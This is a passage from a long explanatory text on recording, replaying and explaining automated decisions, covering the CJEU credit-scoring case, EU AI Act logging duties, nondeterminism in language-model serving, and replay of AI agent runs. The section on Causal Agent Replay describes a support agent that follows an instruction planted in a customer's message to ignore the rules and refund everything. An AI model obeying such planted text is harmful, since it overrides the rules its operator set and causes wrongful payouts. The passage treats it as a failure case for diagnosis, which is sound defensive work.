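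If the score draws on stored customer files (s) or a reply from another company (e), the lender needs copies of those too. A fixed formula uses no randomness, so r is empty. With these records the lender can rerun the decision and then vary one factor at a time. It could in principle record the counterfactual results when it makes each decision and discard the means of replaying it, but it would have to guess which changes people would later ask about.

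In CK's case the record would also have to cover two companies, because the agency rated her but the operator decided what rating was good enough for a phone contract. The agency could explain how different data would have changed her rating, but it could not say whether she would have got the contract unless it also knew the operator's threshold.

Deciding how long to keep all this is harder. CK's dispute was more than five years old when the CJEU ruled, and the other complaint concerned scores going back to 2016. But the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. Old versions of a formula usually contain no personal data, so a company can keep them indefinitely. It has to justify keeping each applicant's inputs, and an obvious reason is that she can still contest the decision.

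### Checking that the explanation is true

CK had already received an explanation that did not match her result, so the Vienna court wanted to know how anyone could verify the next one. Its expert proposed that the agency disclose the formula, the values entered into it, and at least 25 comparable profiles from about the same time. The agency would have had to calculate every profile with the same rule and identify the people profiled.

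The comparison cases matter because one result is weak evidence for a formula. Suppose the invented lender wanted to hide its use of tenure and claimed to weight payment history at 0.55 and income at 0.45. For this applicant, the false formula gives 0.44 + 0.18 = 0.62, which is her real score, so she could repeat the calculation and find nothing wrong. The score of a second applicant with the same payment history and income but a tenure of 0.9 would reveal the false formula, because the real one gives 0.70 and the false one still gives 0.62. With 25 varied cases, a false formula would be very unlikely to match every score, unless the company had invented the cases too. An investigator could check for that if given the applicants' identities.

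Richard de la Tour favoured less disclosure than the expert. He thought people should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he rejected a duty to hand over algorithms, which he thought most people could not understand. He also saw no general duty to disclose other people's data, though he thought anonymised examples might help instead.

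The press release on the final ruling does not contain his test of verifiability, but it does require a description of the procedure actually applied, so describing some other procedure would not be enough. The material needed to verify the description can go to an authority or court. This division makes sense because a formula is a poor explanation for most applicants, but an expert can hardly check the explanation without one.

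### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates systems before anyone complains about them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Five of its articles cover records and explanations.

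| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | design the system to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer | monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | provider | collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
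| 86 | deployer | on request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate their output. Its introduction excludes programs that merely execute rules written by people. The Act would probably not cover the invented lender's hand-written formula, but it would cover a scoring model trained on past loans. The GDPR right covers both if the decision is fully automated and has serious enough effects.

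Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the logs to record events for three purposes: to help identify risks or substantial modifications, to support the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and to let deployers monitor the system in use. The article leaves the choice of events largely to the provider.

The six months in Articles 19 and 26 are a minimum. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Still, a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before a dispute like CK's reached its first court. A deployer must also keep only the logs "under its control", so if the system runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may have few logs of its own and will depend on the provider,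 much as the families in Key Largo depended on Tesla.

### Event records or the means to replay

The AI Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. According to *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the provision, the log for these systems must contain at least

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
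- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

These are records of events, and they need not include how similar the two faces were, the threshold for a match or the version of the model. An investigator with only this minimum could tell that the system matched a passer-by to a wanted person and who confirmed the match, but not how close the match was. The logs need not keep input data from searches without a match, so if the system failed to recognise a wanted person, there might be no trace of the failure.

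There is no such list for credit scoring and other high-risk uses, so a provider could read Article 12 narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, the lender with a trained model could log only the time, the applicant, the score and the outcome. On a broad reading, the log must contain whatever its purposes require. The provider can hardly notice a rise in default values for tenure unless the log shows when the program used them, so each use would be an event relevant to monitoring that the provider would have to record.

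The broad reading fits the text better, since Article 12 ties the events to those purposes. But it helps only if the provider realises in advance that defaults matter. If it doesn't, the result is the unwitting opacity that Cobbe, Lee and Singh describe, which a legal duty to log relevant events cannot remove.

Article 72 is most relevant to gradual misalignment because it obliges the provider to look for problems, not just wait for complaints. However, it doesn't prescribe a method, and it doesn't require a frozen baseline or a rerun of old cases.

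None of the five articles requires the ability to replay a decision. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, which should help to establish how it worked. But a replay also needs a runnable copy of the model and the inputs for the particular case, and those inputs may be gone after six months. Article 73 comes closer. After a serious incident, a provider investigating the system may not alter it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A similar rule might have prevented the visit to the service centre that nearly destroyed the evidence in Key Largo. Article 73 does not, however, protect anything lost before someone recognises the incident.

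The duties to explain decisions put more pressure on companies to keep intermediate states. Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. Such decisions can fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. The article's right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A deployer that has stored only a score will struggle to state the main elements of a refusal based on it. CDBF suggests that the ruling in CK's case could guide how courts interpret Article 86. If courts follow that suggestion, deployers will need access to the factors behind each score, and providers will have to design systems that supply those factors.

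### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act to simplify how it takes effect. The logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The GDPR right to an explanation already applies, so for now the ruling in CK's case is a more pressing reason than the logging duty for a credit agency to improve its records.

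Technical standards could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Providers that follow it would be presumed to comply with the AI Act only if it became a European standard and the EU published its reference in the Official Journal. Even then, the presumption would cover only the requirements that the standard addresses. If a logging standard concentrates on formats and types of events, a provider could follow it and still be unable to re-execute a decision.

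### Whether disclosure makes a system accountable

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency does not produce accountability by itself. Disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it, and an organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of material. They also argue that looking inside a program is not the same as understanding how it behaves among the people and institutions that use it.

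*Accountable algorithms*, by Kroll and his co-authors, makes the more technical objection that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts often cannot predict a program's behaviour from its code, and the code alone does not prove that the organisation used it for a particular decision. Publication can also help people game the system. The paper therefore favours cryptographic proof.

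CK's case supports much of this criticism. She had a legal right to information, a final court decision in her favour and a reply from the agency, and she still did not know why the operator had refused her. Publishing the agency's formula would not have shown whether the agency had used it for her rating. A cryptographic proof could have shown this if the agency had committed to the formula beforehand, but not whether the data about CK was correct or the formula reasonable.

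But the same case shows why records matter. The Vienna court could doubt the agency's explanation because it could compare that explanation with the profile the agency had generated. In the 2018 complaint, too, the scores sent to other companies contradicted the agency's denial. If neither agency had kept those results, each could have repeated its account and nobody could have disproved it. The criticism is therefore strong against the idea that disclosure is enough, but much weaker against a duty to keep records that a court can compel a company to produce. Reviewability, as Cobbe and her co-authors describe it, depends on such records.

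The weak point is the reviewer, because the person concerned depends on the authority's skill and speed. The Vienna court worried that if only an authority or court saw the protected material, that person might be unable to check the explanation or contest the decision. PPC Land reports that in the 2018 complaint, the data protection authority missed its six-month deadline and the case passed to the Federal Administrative Court. That court ruled in May 2025, almost six and a half years after the complaint, and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

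## Making a language model give the same answer twice

An expert who doubts the invented lender's score can repeat the calculation and will get 0.62 every time. If the lender had used a language model instead, the expert might resubmit the same application and get a different assessment, even though nobody had changed the model or its settings.

Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because the scores vary slightly between runs.

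### How the order of additions changes an answer

Chips store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The company also added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

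This can change which token the model picks. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, token A's score is the sum of 100 and seven values of 0.4, and token B's score is 101.

| Order of additions for A | Calculation | Score of A | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| one after another | 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, seven times | 100 | B |
| in two halves | the first half gives 100, the second gives 1.6, and 101.6 rounds to 102 | 102 | A |

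Real chips keep more digits, so rounding changes the choice only when two scores are almost equal. But a long answer contains many choices, and each token affects the scores for later ones. One different token can change the rest of the answer or lead an agent to call a different tool.

### Why other people's requests matter

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. The lab found it mostly wrong to blame a language model's varying answers on the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores may finish their work, although this is a common explanation.

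The company attributes the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. For each operation, the GPU runs a small program called a *kernel*, which divides the work among the cores. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel may split each sum between cores and combine the parts. In the example above, a busy server would add the numbers one after another and write B, while a quiet server would add them in two halves and write A.

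An operator who resent exactly the same batch would get the same results. A user cannot control the other requests in the batch, so the server appears nondeterministic to them.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether unmodified serving software gives repeatable results. Repeated runs gave identical results when the hardware, software and batch size were fixed, except with some kernels for models with compressed weights. These kernels let each core add to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the results for the original request, but the wording of the added requests made no difference. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) notes that these parts have limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on the other requests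 being processed.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with publicly available weights. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

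If someone had stored one of these answers and rerun the prompt once under the same conditions, the chance of an exact match would have been at most about 8%. A mismatch would therefore be no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the record.

Both birthplaces are correct, but load can also change whether an answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller Qwen model on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load, again always taking the highest-scoring token. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an operator who monitored only the average would hardly have noticed. If one of those 33 answers had decided a person's application, the outcome would have depended on how busy the server was.

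### Fixing the order, one operation at a time

*Batch-invariant computation* adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. To achieve this, Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up many numbers.

The simplest operation is normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size and so has to add up their squares. A kernel normally gives each list to one core, and in a large batch each core works through several lists in turn. The order of addition changes only if the batch is small and the kernel splits a list between idle cores. The easiest fix is never to split a list. This leaves some cores idle, but small batches run quickly anyway.

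In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. Kernels divide the result into tiles and give each tile to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so a standard kernel may also split each sum among several cores. It may also use a different chip instruction for small batches, and different instructions can add numbers in different orders. The fix is to use the same tile size and instruction for every batch. With this fix, the company's kernel ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

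Attention is harder to make repeatable. It combines information from all the earlier tokens, and servers cache intermediate results for those tokens to avoid recomputing them. The order of additions can therefore also depend on how much of the text is already in the cache.

Suppose a kernel handles 32 tokens at a time and 80 of a text's 128 tokens are in the cache. If it processes the cached and new tokens separately, it uses three blocks for the first 80 and two for the remaining 48. With an empty cache it uses four blocks for the whole text, so it groups the additions differently. The fix is to add the new tokens to the cache first and then process everything in the same four blocks.

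Long texts need a further change, because kernels split them between cores and vary the number of pieces with the load. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of a piece instead, so it always splits this text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard software.

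### What serving software offers in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models on servers, now include deterministic modes, which operators have to switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta version for recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. vLLM Ascend's *Batch Invariance* describes a version for two generations of Ascend chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says that its mode also works at temperatures above 0. The software then draws tokens using a stored *seed*, a number that determines the sequence of random choices.

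Estimates of the overhead of deterministic inference vary widely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM-42* (2026) measured it in different setups.

| Source | Setup | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | small model, one GPU | 62% more time |
| Zhang and colleagues | small model, four GPUs, SGLang | 10 to 33% more time |
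| *LLM-42* | one request that needs determinism joins a batch | the whole batch produces 56% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | two larger models, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token in SGLang, 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM |

Xin and colleagues compared these modes with their own system, Detent, and the worst results came from overloaded servers with growing queues. Still, their figures suggest that an operator of a busy service would need a good reason to switch on either mode.

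Several groups have looked for faster methods. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes the settings that would otherwise change with the batch, and its developers report only 4 to 17% more time per token. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding batches so that they always have the same shape. *LLM-42* generates tokens at full speed, checks them using a fixed order of additions, and redoes those that don't match. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built for its own models, and DeepSeek says the loss of speed is minimal. The existing modes therefore seem to be slow more because of limited engineering than because of a basic limit.

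The main reason for this work is to keep reinforcement learning stable, rather than to support accountability. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. One program usually generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities, and small differences between the two can make training collapse. *LLM-42* suggests that overhead explains why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification, not for ordinary customers.

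### Gaps in the guarantee

Deterministic modes do not make every model deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that vLLM and SGLang produced in these modes under different conditions. Three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. In both vLLM configurations, Gemma's scores for a prompt processed in pieces never matched its scores for the same prompt processed all at once. The test is strict, because tiny differences in scores usually leave the chosen token unchanged. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3 model, so an operator should check the list before relying on the mode.

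Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved, under stated assumptions, that scheduling and caching cannot change its scores. But it runs on only one GPU, and the proof doesn't cover a change of hardware or compiler.

Large models need several GPUs, which often share the work by *tensor parallelism*. Each GPU holds part of every layer and computes a partial sum, which it combines with those of the other GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds on competition maths problems, using 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On average, a problem received 12 different answers with the standard software and 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels. Their own kernels, which add in the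 same tree-shaped order for every number of GPUs tested, always produced one answer per problem. Their complete system took 22 to 63% longer than the standard software.

Different types of chip also add numbers in different built-in orders, so a deterministic mode alone cannot make their results match. To get around this, Cankaya wrote an emulator of the chips that runs on an ordinary processor. For parts of a small Qwen model, it matched the intermediate results from four types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit. An auditor could use such a program to check an answer without owning the original hardware. The emulator does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use.

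### What to store for one answer

Cankaya argues that operators can avoid slow kernels if they record the batch size at every step, which adds one number per token. His list of requirements covers the calculation but not the choice of tokens. The table adds the requirements for that choice and assigns each item to a term in the formula y = f(x, v, s, r, e).

| Term | What to store |
|---|---|
| x | the full prompt, including any instructions that the operator added |
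| v | the exact weights in the numerical format used |
| v | the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens |
| v | the sampling settings, such as temperature |
| v | the software versions and kernels |
| v | the type and number of chips, and how they shared the model |
| s | which part of the prompt was in the cache, and how the server divided the rest |
| r | the seed, if the temperature is above 0 |
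| e | the batch size at each step, because it depends on other people's requests |

A fixed seed alone does not guarantee the same answer, because it repeats the random draws but not the probabilities they apply to. Zhang and colleagues got 12 different answers with fixed seeds. Software updates can also change the results. In Cankaya's tests, one major update of Nvidia's software changed intermediate results by 1 to 5%, while a later minor update changed nothing on the chip he tested. Two cards of the same type from different cloud companies also gave identical results.

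The weights take up the most space. At two bytes per number, the Qwen model in the Feynman experiment needs about 470 gigabytes, but the operator has to store only one copy for all its answers. If the server is batch-invariant, the operator doesn't need to store batch sizes. If the server also passes tests like those of Qin and colleagues, the operator can leave out the state of the cache.

### When the provider retires the model

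A customer of a hosted model can usually save the prompt, settings and answer, but not the weights or the batch sizes. Rerunning the model therefore depends on the provider, and outsiders can't do it once the provider withdraws the model. A dispute like CK's, which was more than five years old when the CJEU ruled, could still be going on after that.

The safest protection is to choose a model with public weights and keep a copy of both the weights and the software that runs them. If a closed model has been replaced, an outsider can still play back the saved answer, which can establish what the model answered if the log is tamper-evident. But nobody can test how the old model would have answered a corrected application, and testing the provider's newer model is no substitute.

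A court could order the provider to rerun the old model if the provider still had the weights. The other side would need to verify that these were the right weights. Kroll and his co-authors propose cryptographic commitments for decision rules, and the same method would help here. The provider could publish a fingerprint of the weights when it released the model, and an expert could later check the file used for the rerun against that fingerprint.

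Before the model becomes unavailable, users who expect disputes can also run important cases many times, perhaps varying details such as income or tenure, and store the range of answers. Like the lender that stores counterfactual results in advance, they have to guess what people will later ask. The stored answers could also serve as a frozen baseline for later comparisons, though nondeterminism weakens these because a changed answer may reflect only the server's load.

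### What an identical answer proves

An exact match is strong evidence that the recorded model, prompt and settings produced the recorded answer. Cankaya proposes using such matches to check operators who might misreport what their computers do. An auditor would need to re-run only a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of all records were false, re-running 3,200 chosen at random would have a 96% chance of uncovering at least one. Checks that tolerate small differences are easier to run but leave a dishonest operator some room to hide changes.

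A match doesn't show that the answer was right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. A match also doesn't explain the answer. If a language model had refused the lender's applicant because it misread her tenure, an exact re-execution would repeat the refusal without revealing the mistake.

Determinism makes counterfactual replay easier to interpret. If the expert corrects the tenure and the refusal becomes an approval, server load cannot be the reason. But any edit to the prompt slightly changes the scores, so if two tokens were almost tied, an irrelevant edit could have reversed the decision too. The expert should therefore also try edits that ought to make no difference, such as rewording a sentence, and see whether the refusal stands.

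## Re-running an AI agent from a recorded step

An agent may call a language model dozens of times, and each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next call. Hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, so a rerun from the beginning may diverge early and never reach the situation in which the agent made its mistake. Engineers therefore restore the recorded run up to the step they want to examine and continue from there. To do this, they need a recording of everything the next step depended on. Even with a complete recording, they can't return the outside world to its earlier state, for example by recalling an email the agent sent.

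### Events instead of a transcript

A transcript shows a run as a series of messages, which is easy to read but hides differences between them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a transcript in which the same payment instruction appears twice. The reader can't tell whether the payment service paid twice or the software displayed one payment twice. Jarmak recommends a stream of *typed events* instead, in which each record shows what happened, which component produced the record and how it relates to earlier ones.

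ActiveGraph, the software described in *The Log is the Agent*, stores each event with an identifier, a type, its content, the component that produced it, the time, and usually the identifier of the event that triggered it. A model request and its response are separate events. In the demonstration, an agent researches three sample companies for an investor. It makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and the log contains 671 events.

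One of the agent's claims is that a company's quarterly revenue grew 28% to $42 million. The log links the claim to the model request that produced it and to the document it came from, so a reader can check the claim against the document. If the figures differ, the model misread the document; otherwise, any error was already in the source.

Keeping observations apart from interpretations is especially important when a model describes its own actions. If an agent writes that it has issued a refund, the text shows only what the model wrote, and the evidence for the refund is the payment service's reply. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) enforces this distinction in a formal model of such software. Code that reacts to events can request an outside action, but only the component that carried out the action can record the result. Nakajima also created ActiveGraph, and wrote the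 later paper to check which of the earlier paper's claims hold and under what conditions.

### Strict and permissive replay

ActiveGraph looks up a stored model response by a hash of the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It looks up a stored tool result by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. Changing one comma in a prompt changes the hash, so ActiveGraph finds no stored response.

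A replay can match the record only if the code around the model behaves the same way each time. If a program inserts the current time into a prompt, for example, no replay will match. ActiveGraph's rules require programs to take the time from recorded events and to get identifiers from a reproducible generator, but nothing enforces these rules in advance. Violations show up only in strict mode, which stops at the first event that differs from the record.

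In *permissive* replay, the default when someone loads a run, a request that matches the record receives the stored response. A request that doesn't match goes to the live model, whose answer becomes a new event. Engineers need strict mode to check whether a record is reproducible, and permissive mode to try a new prompt. Trying a new prompt this way produces a run that mixes old and new answers, so the engineer has to keep track of which are which.

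Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder is strict by default. It ends a replay if a model call has no recorded response, if a tool call doesn't match, or if a recorded response is left over at the end. The last rule detects an agent that skipped a step. With the permissive option, the recorder continues and notes each divergence, but it can send unsupported model calls to the real provider.

Identical requests have the same hash. An agent that checks an order twice sends the same request each time, but the answer may be "pending" at first and "shipped" later. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls to each tool instead of hashing them, so that the second call to a tool receives the second recorded answer. The software stops if the number of calls to a tool changes, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls to different tools.

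The order of events can change an outcome even if every stored response is correct. In Nakajima's example, two pieces of code react to the same event, one by setting a value to 1 and the other by setting it to 2. The result depends on which change the software processes last. ActiveGraph processes events in a fixed order, so replays agree with each other. That order belongs to v in the formula y = f(x, v, s, r, e), because an update that changed the order could change an agent's decision even if the model stayed the same.

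### Where a run can branch

ActiveGraph can also create a *fork*, a new run that shares its beginning with an old one. It copies the events up to a chosen point and rebuilds the agent's state from them using the stored responses before calling the model again. If an engineer changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The original run is unchanged. The shared events keep their identifiers, so anyone can confirm that both runs began in the same way, and the software lists the differences after the fork.

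Not every point is suitable for a fork. Suppose that the original run charged a customer's card.

| Start of the fork | What the copied record contains | Can the new run continue? |
|---|---|---|
| before the request to charge the card | nothing about the charge | yes, but the customer has still paid |
| between the request and the reply | a request with an unknown outcome | no, because the charge may or may not have gone through |
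| after the recorded reply | the request and its outcome | yes, if the software uses the stored reply and does not charge the card again |

Nakajima checked all 317,296 possible starting points in 5,540 public logs. The software could rebuild the recorded state at every one. However, 36,251, or about 11%, fell between a model request and its answer, so a run could not safely continue from there. Another 120,969 were safe only if the software used a stored answer instead of asking again.

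The first row of the table contains the hardest problem. The charge is missing from the fork's log but is still in the bank's records, and the customer may already have complained. To learn what the agent would have done without the charge, an engineer has to run it in an environment where the charge never happened, usually a simulated one. Nakajima compared 121 existing forks with their parent runs and found that all 16,625 shared events matched. None of these forks went back past an outside effect, so the evidence from real use covers only the easy case.

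An error message doesn't show whether an action took place, because a remote service can complete part of a request before it fails. The reply may also get lost. In an example from Jarmak, an agent requests a support ticket, the service creates it, and the agent's program crashes before it saves the reply. If the program sends the request again, the service creates a second ticket. The usual protection is to attach the same key to both requests, so that the service recognises the repetition and returns the first result. This only works if the service supports such keys, and many tools that an agent can use may not.

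A cautious default helps where such protection is missing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder sorts tools by what they can change. When the recording contains no result for a call that could change something, the tool runs live only if the operator has already allowed that class of tool. Tools with unknown effects need separate permission.

### Which step led to the failure

*Causal Agent Replay* uses restarts to find the step that caused a failure. In its main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and refund everything. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, though a reader of the log might blame that step. When another language model is asked to pick the step from the transcript, even the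 best method is right only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark the paper cites.

The method has four parts.

1. The software restores the state before step k, which consists of the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the complete message history.
2. It changes that step. It can draw the agent's action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step on.
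3. It lets the agent continue to the end many times, because each continuation may turn out differently.
4. It scores each ending, for example by whether the agent issued a refund, and reports how far the failure rate shifted, with a confidence interval.

Drawing an action again with the same instructions and model shows whether the outcome could still have been different at that step. Researchers also apply this technique to single sentences of a model's written reasoning.

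The results need careful reading because resampling one step also resamples every later step. Suppose the support agent obeys the planted instruction in 40% of runs, and did so in the recorded one.

| Step drawn again | Refunds in the new runs |
|---|---|
| looks up the order | 40% |
| decides to give a refund | 40% |
| issues the refund | 100% |
| writes the confirmation | 100% |

Re-running the agent from the lookup seems to help as much as re-running it from the decision, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. The method therefore selects the latest step from which re-running still makes a clear difference, called the *point of commitment*. In this example, that step is the decision to give a refund.

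When a failure requires two mistakes, the software estimates *Shapley values*, which divide the responsibility between steps. It holds the steps to their recorded actions one after another, in different orders, measures how much each step adds to the failure rate, and averages those increases.

One of the paper's tests uses an artificial process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The known total effect is 0.91, which fits a probability of 0.3 that each step goes wrong when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Keeping the first step's recorded error adds 0.21 to the failure rate if the second step is redrawn and 0.70 if the second step's error is also kept, an average of 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would have given 0.91 for the first and 0.70 for the second, which add up to more than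 the total effect. In another test with three steps, the software correctly identified the middle one as decisive.

These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known. The processes are artificial and the demonstrations use simulated tools, so the paper doesn't establish that the method finds the causes of failures in real agents. It also gives no figure for the action-match rate, its measure of replay fidelity. It mentions exact replay only for a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

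Real tools would complicate the third part of the method, because the agent may request information it never requested in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes between answering with live tools and answering with stored responses. Live tools return current data, which may have changed since the incident. Stored responses don't cover new requests. A frozen copy of the whole database could answer both old and new requests, but someone has to make the copy before the incident or reconstruct it afterwards.

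### An invented example with 20 runs on each side

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with an agent. An applicant leaves the tenure field blank, and a tool returns a tenure of 0.5 without marking it as a default. The agent refuses her, although her true tenure of 0.9 would have been enough for approval. The lender counts a run as a failure if the agent refuses her without asking about her tenure.

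An engineer restores the run to the moment before the agent reads the tool's result. The engineer then continues the run 20 times with the original result, and 18 of those runs fail. For another 20 runs, the engineer changes the result to show that the field was blank, and four fail.

The failure rates are 90% and 20%, with 95% confidence intervals of 70 to 97% and 8 to 42%, calculated using the method *Causal Agent Replay* uses for failure rates. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For this application, with this model and these tools, reporting the blank field makes wrongful refusals much rarer.

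If these rates are exact, then out of 100 possible runs, 90 fail with the original result and at most 20 fail with both the original and the changed result. The change would therefore prevent at least 70 of the 90 failures, or 78%. It would probably have prevented the original refusal, but the experiment can't prove it.

The difference also does not show that the missing warning was the only cause. Four runs failed even with the warning, and a general instruction to check for default values might have worked just as well. The changed result is also longer than the original and draws attention to the tenure field. A third set of runs could use a result that is equally long and mentions tenure, but still presents 0.5 as the applicant's own answer. If those runs failed as often as the original ones, the information about the blank field would be the likely reason for the improvement.

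Twenty runs of one application also provide little evidence about other applicants. If the engineer tried changes at ten steps and reported only the one that made the largest difference, that difference would probably be exaggerated. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) argues that a fork allows a controlled comparison but does not by itself prove a cause. The experimenter still has to state what was controlled, how many times the runs were repeated and what else could explain the result.

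### How close is close enough

Re-running an agent from a recorded step assumes that the restored run resembles the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this assumption in AppWorld, a simulated world of messaging, music and payment apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 without calling a model, so any difference from the original runs had to come from the environment.

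They seeded the random number generator either once at the start or again before every interaction, and ran each case twice. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the archive both times.

| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| printed text, database changes and test result | 42 | 68 |
| database changes and test result | 66 | 70 |
| test result | 70 | 70 |

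The choice of seeding makes a difference of 26 runs under the strictest measure and four under the second. One long run never finished, so its end state is unknown in both columns.

The gap shrinks because most of the mismatches were in the text. In 25 runs with a single seed, the printed expiry details of login tokens differed from the record. Liu and Lu let the remaining code run anyway, and 24 of the 25 reached the recorded database state and test result, while the other never finished. Rejecting all 25 as failed replays would have been too strict for someone interested only in the end state.

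That conclusion depends on the code being fixed. A live agent reads the printed text, and a different expiry time might lead it to act differently. In an experiment like the lender's, where the model continues from the restored state, a text mismatch just before the restart deserves more attention than one that only affects a log.

Conversely, a replay can pass every check and still differ in something that nobody compared. Liu and Lu tested two replays of one run. Both replays matched the archive in text, database and test result. The researchers then sent each the same request for a password reset code. The replies were identical, but the apps stored different data because their random number generators were at different points in their sequences. When the researchers gave both generators the same seed before the request, the difference disappeared.

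Login tokens caused a more serious difference in the same run. Repeated logins produced the same token when the seed was reset before every interaction, while the replay with a single seed had 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then added a few commands that logged out and tried to change a playlist using the first token. Logging out cancels the current token, which was the same as the first one in the replay with identical tokens, so the change failed. In the other replay, the first token still worked and the playlist gained an entry. The environment kept its list of cancelled tokens outside the databases that the check covered.

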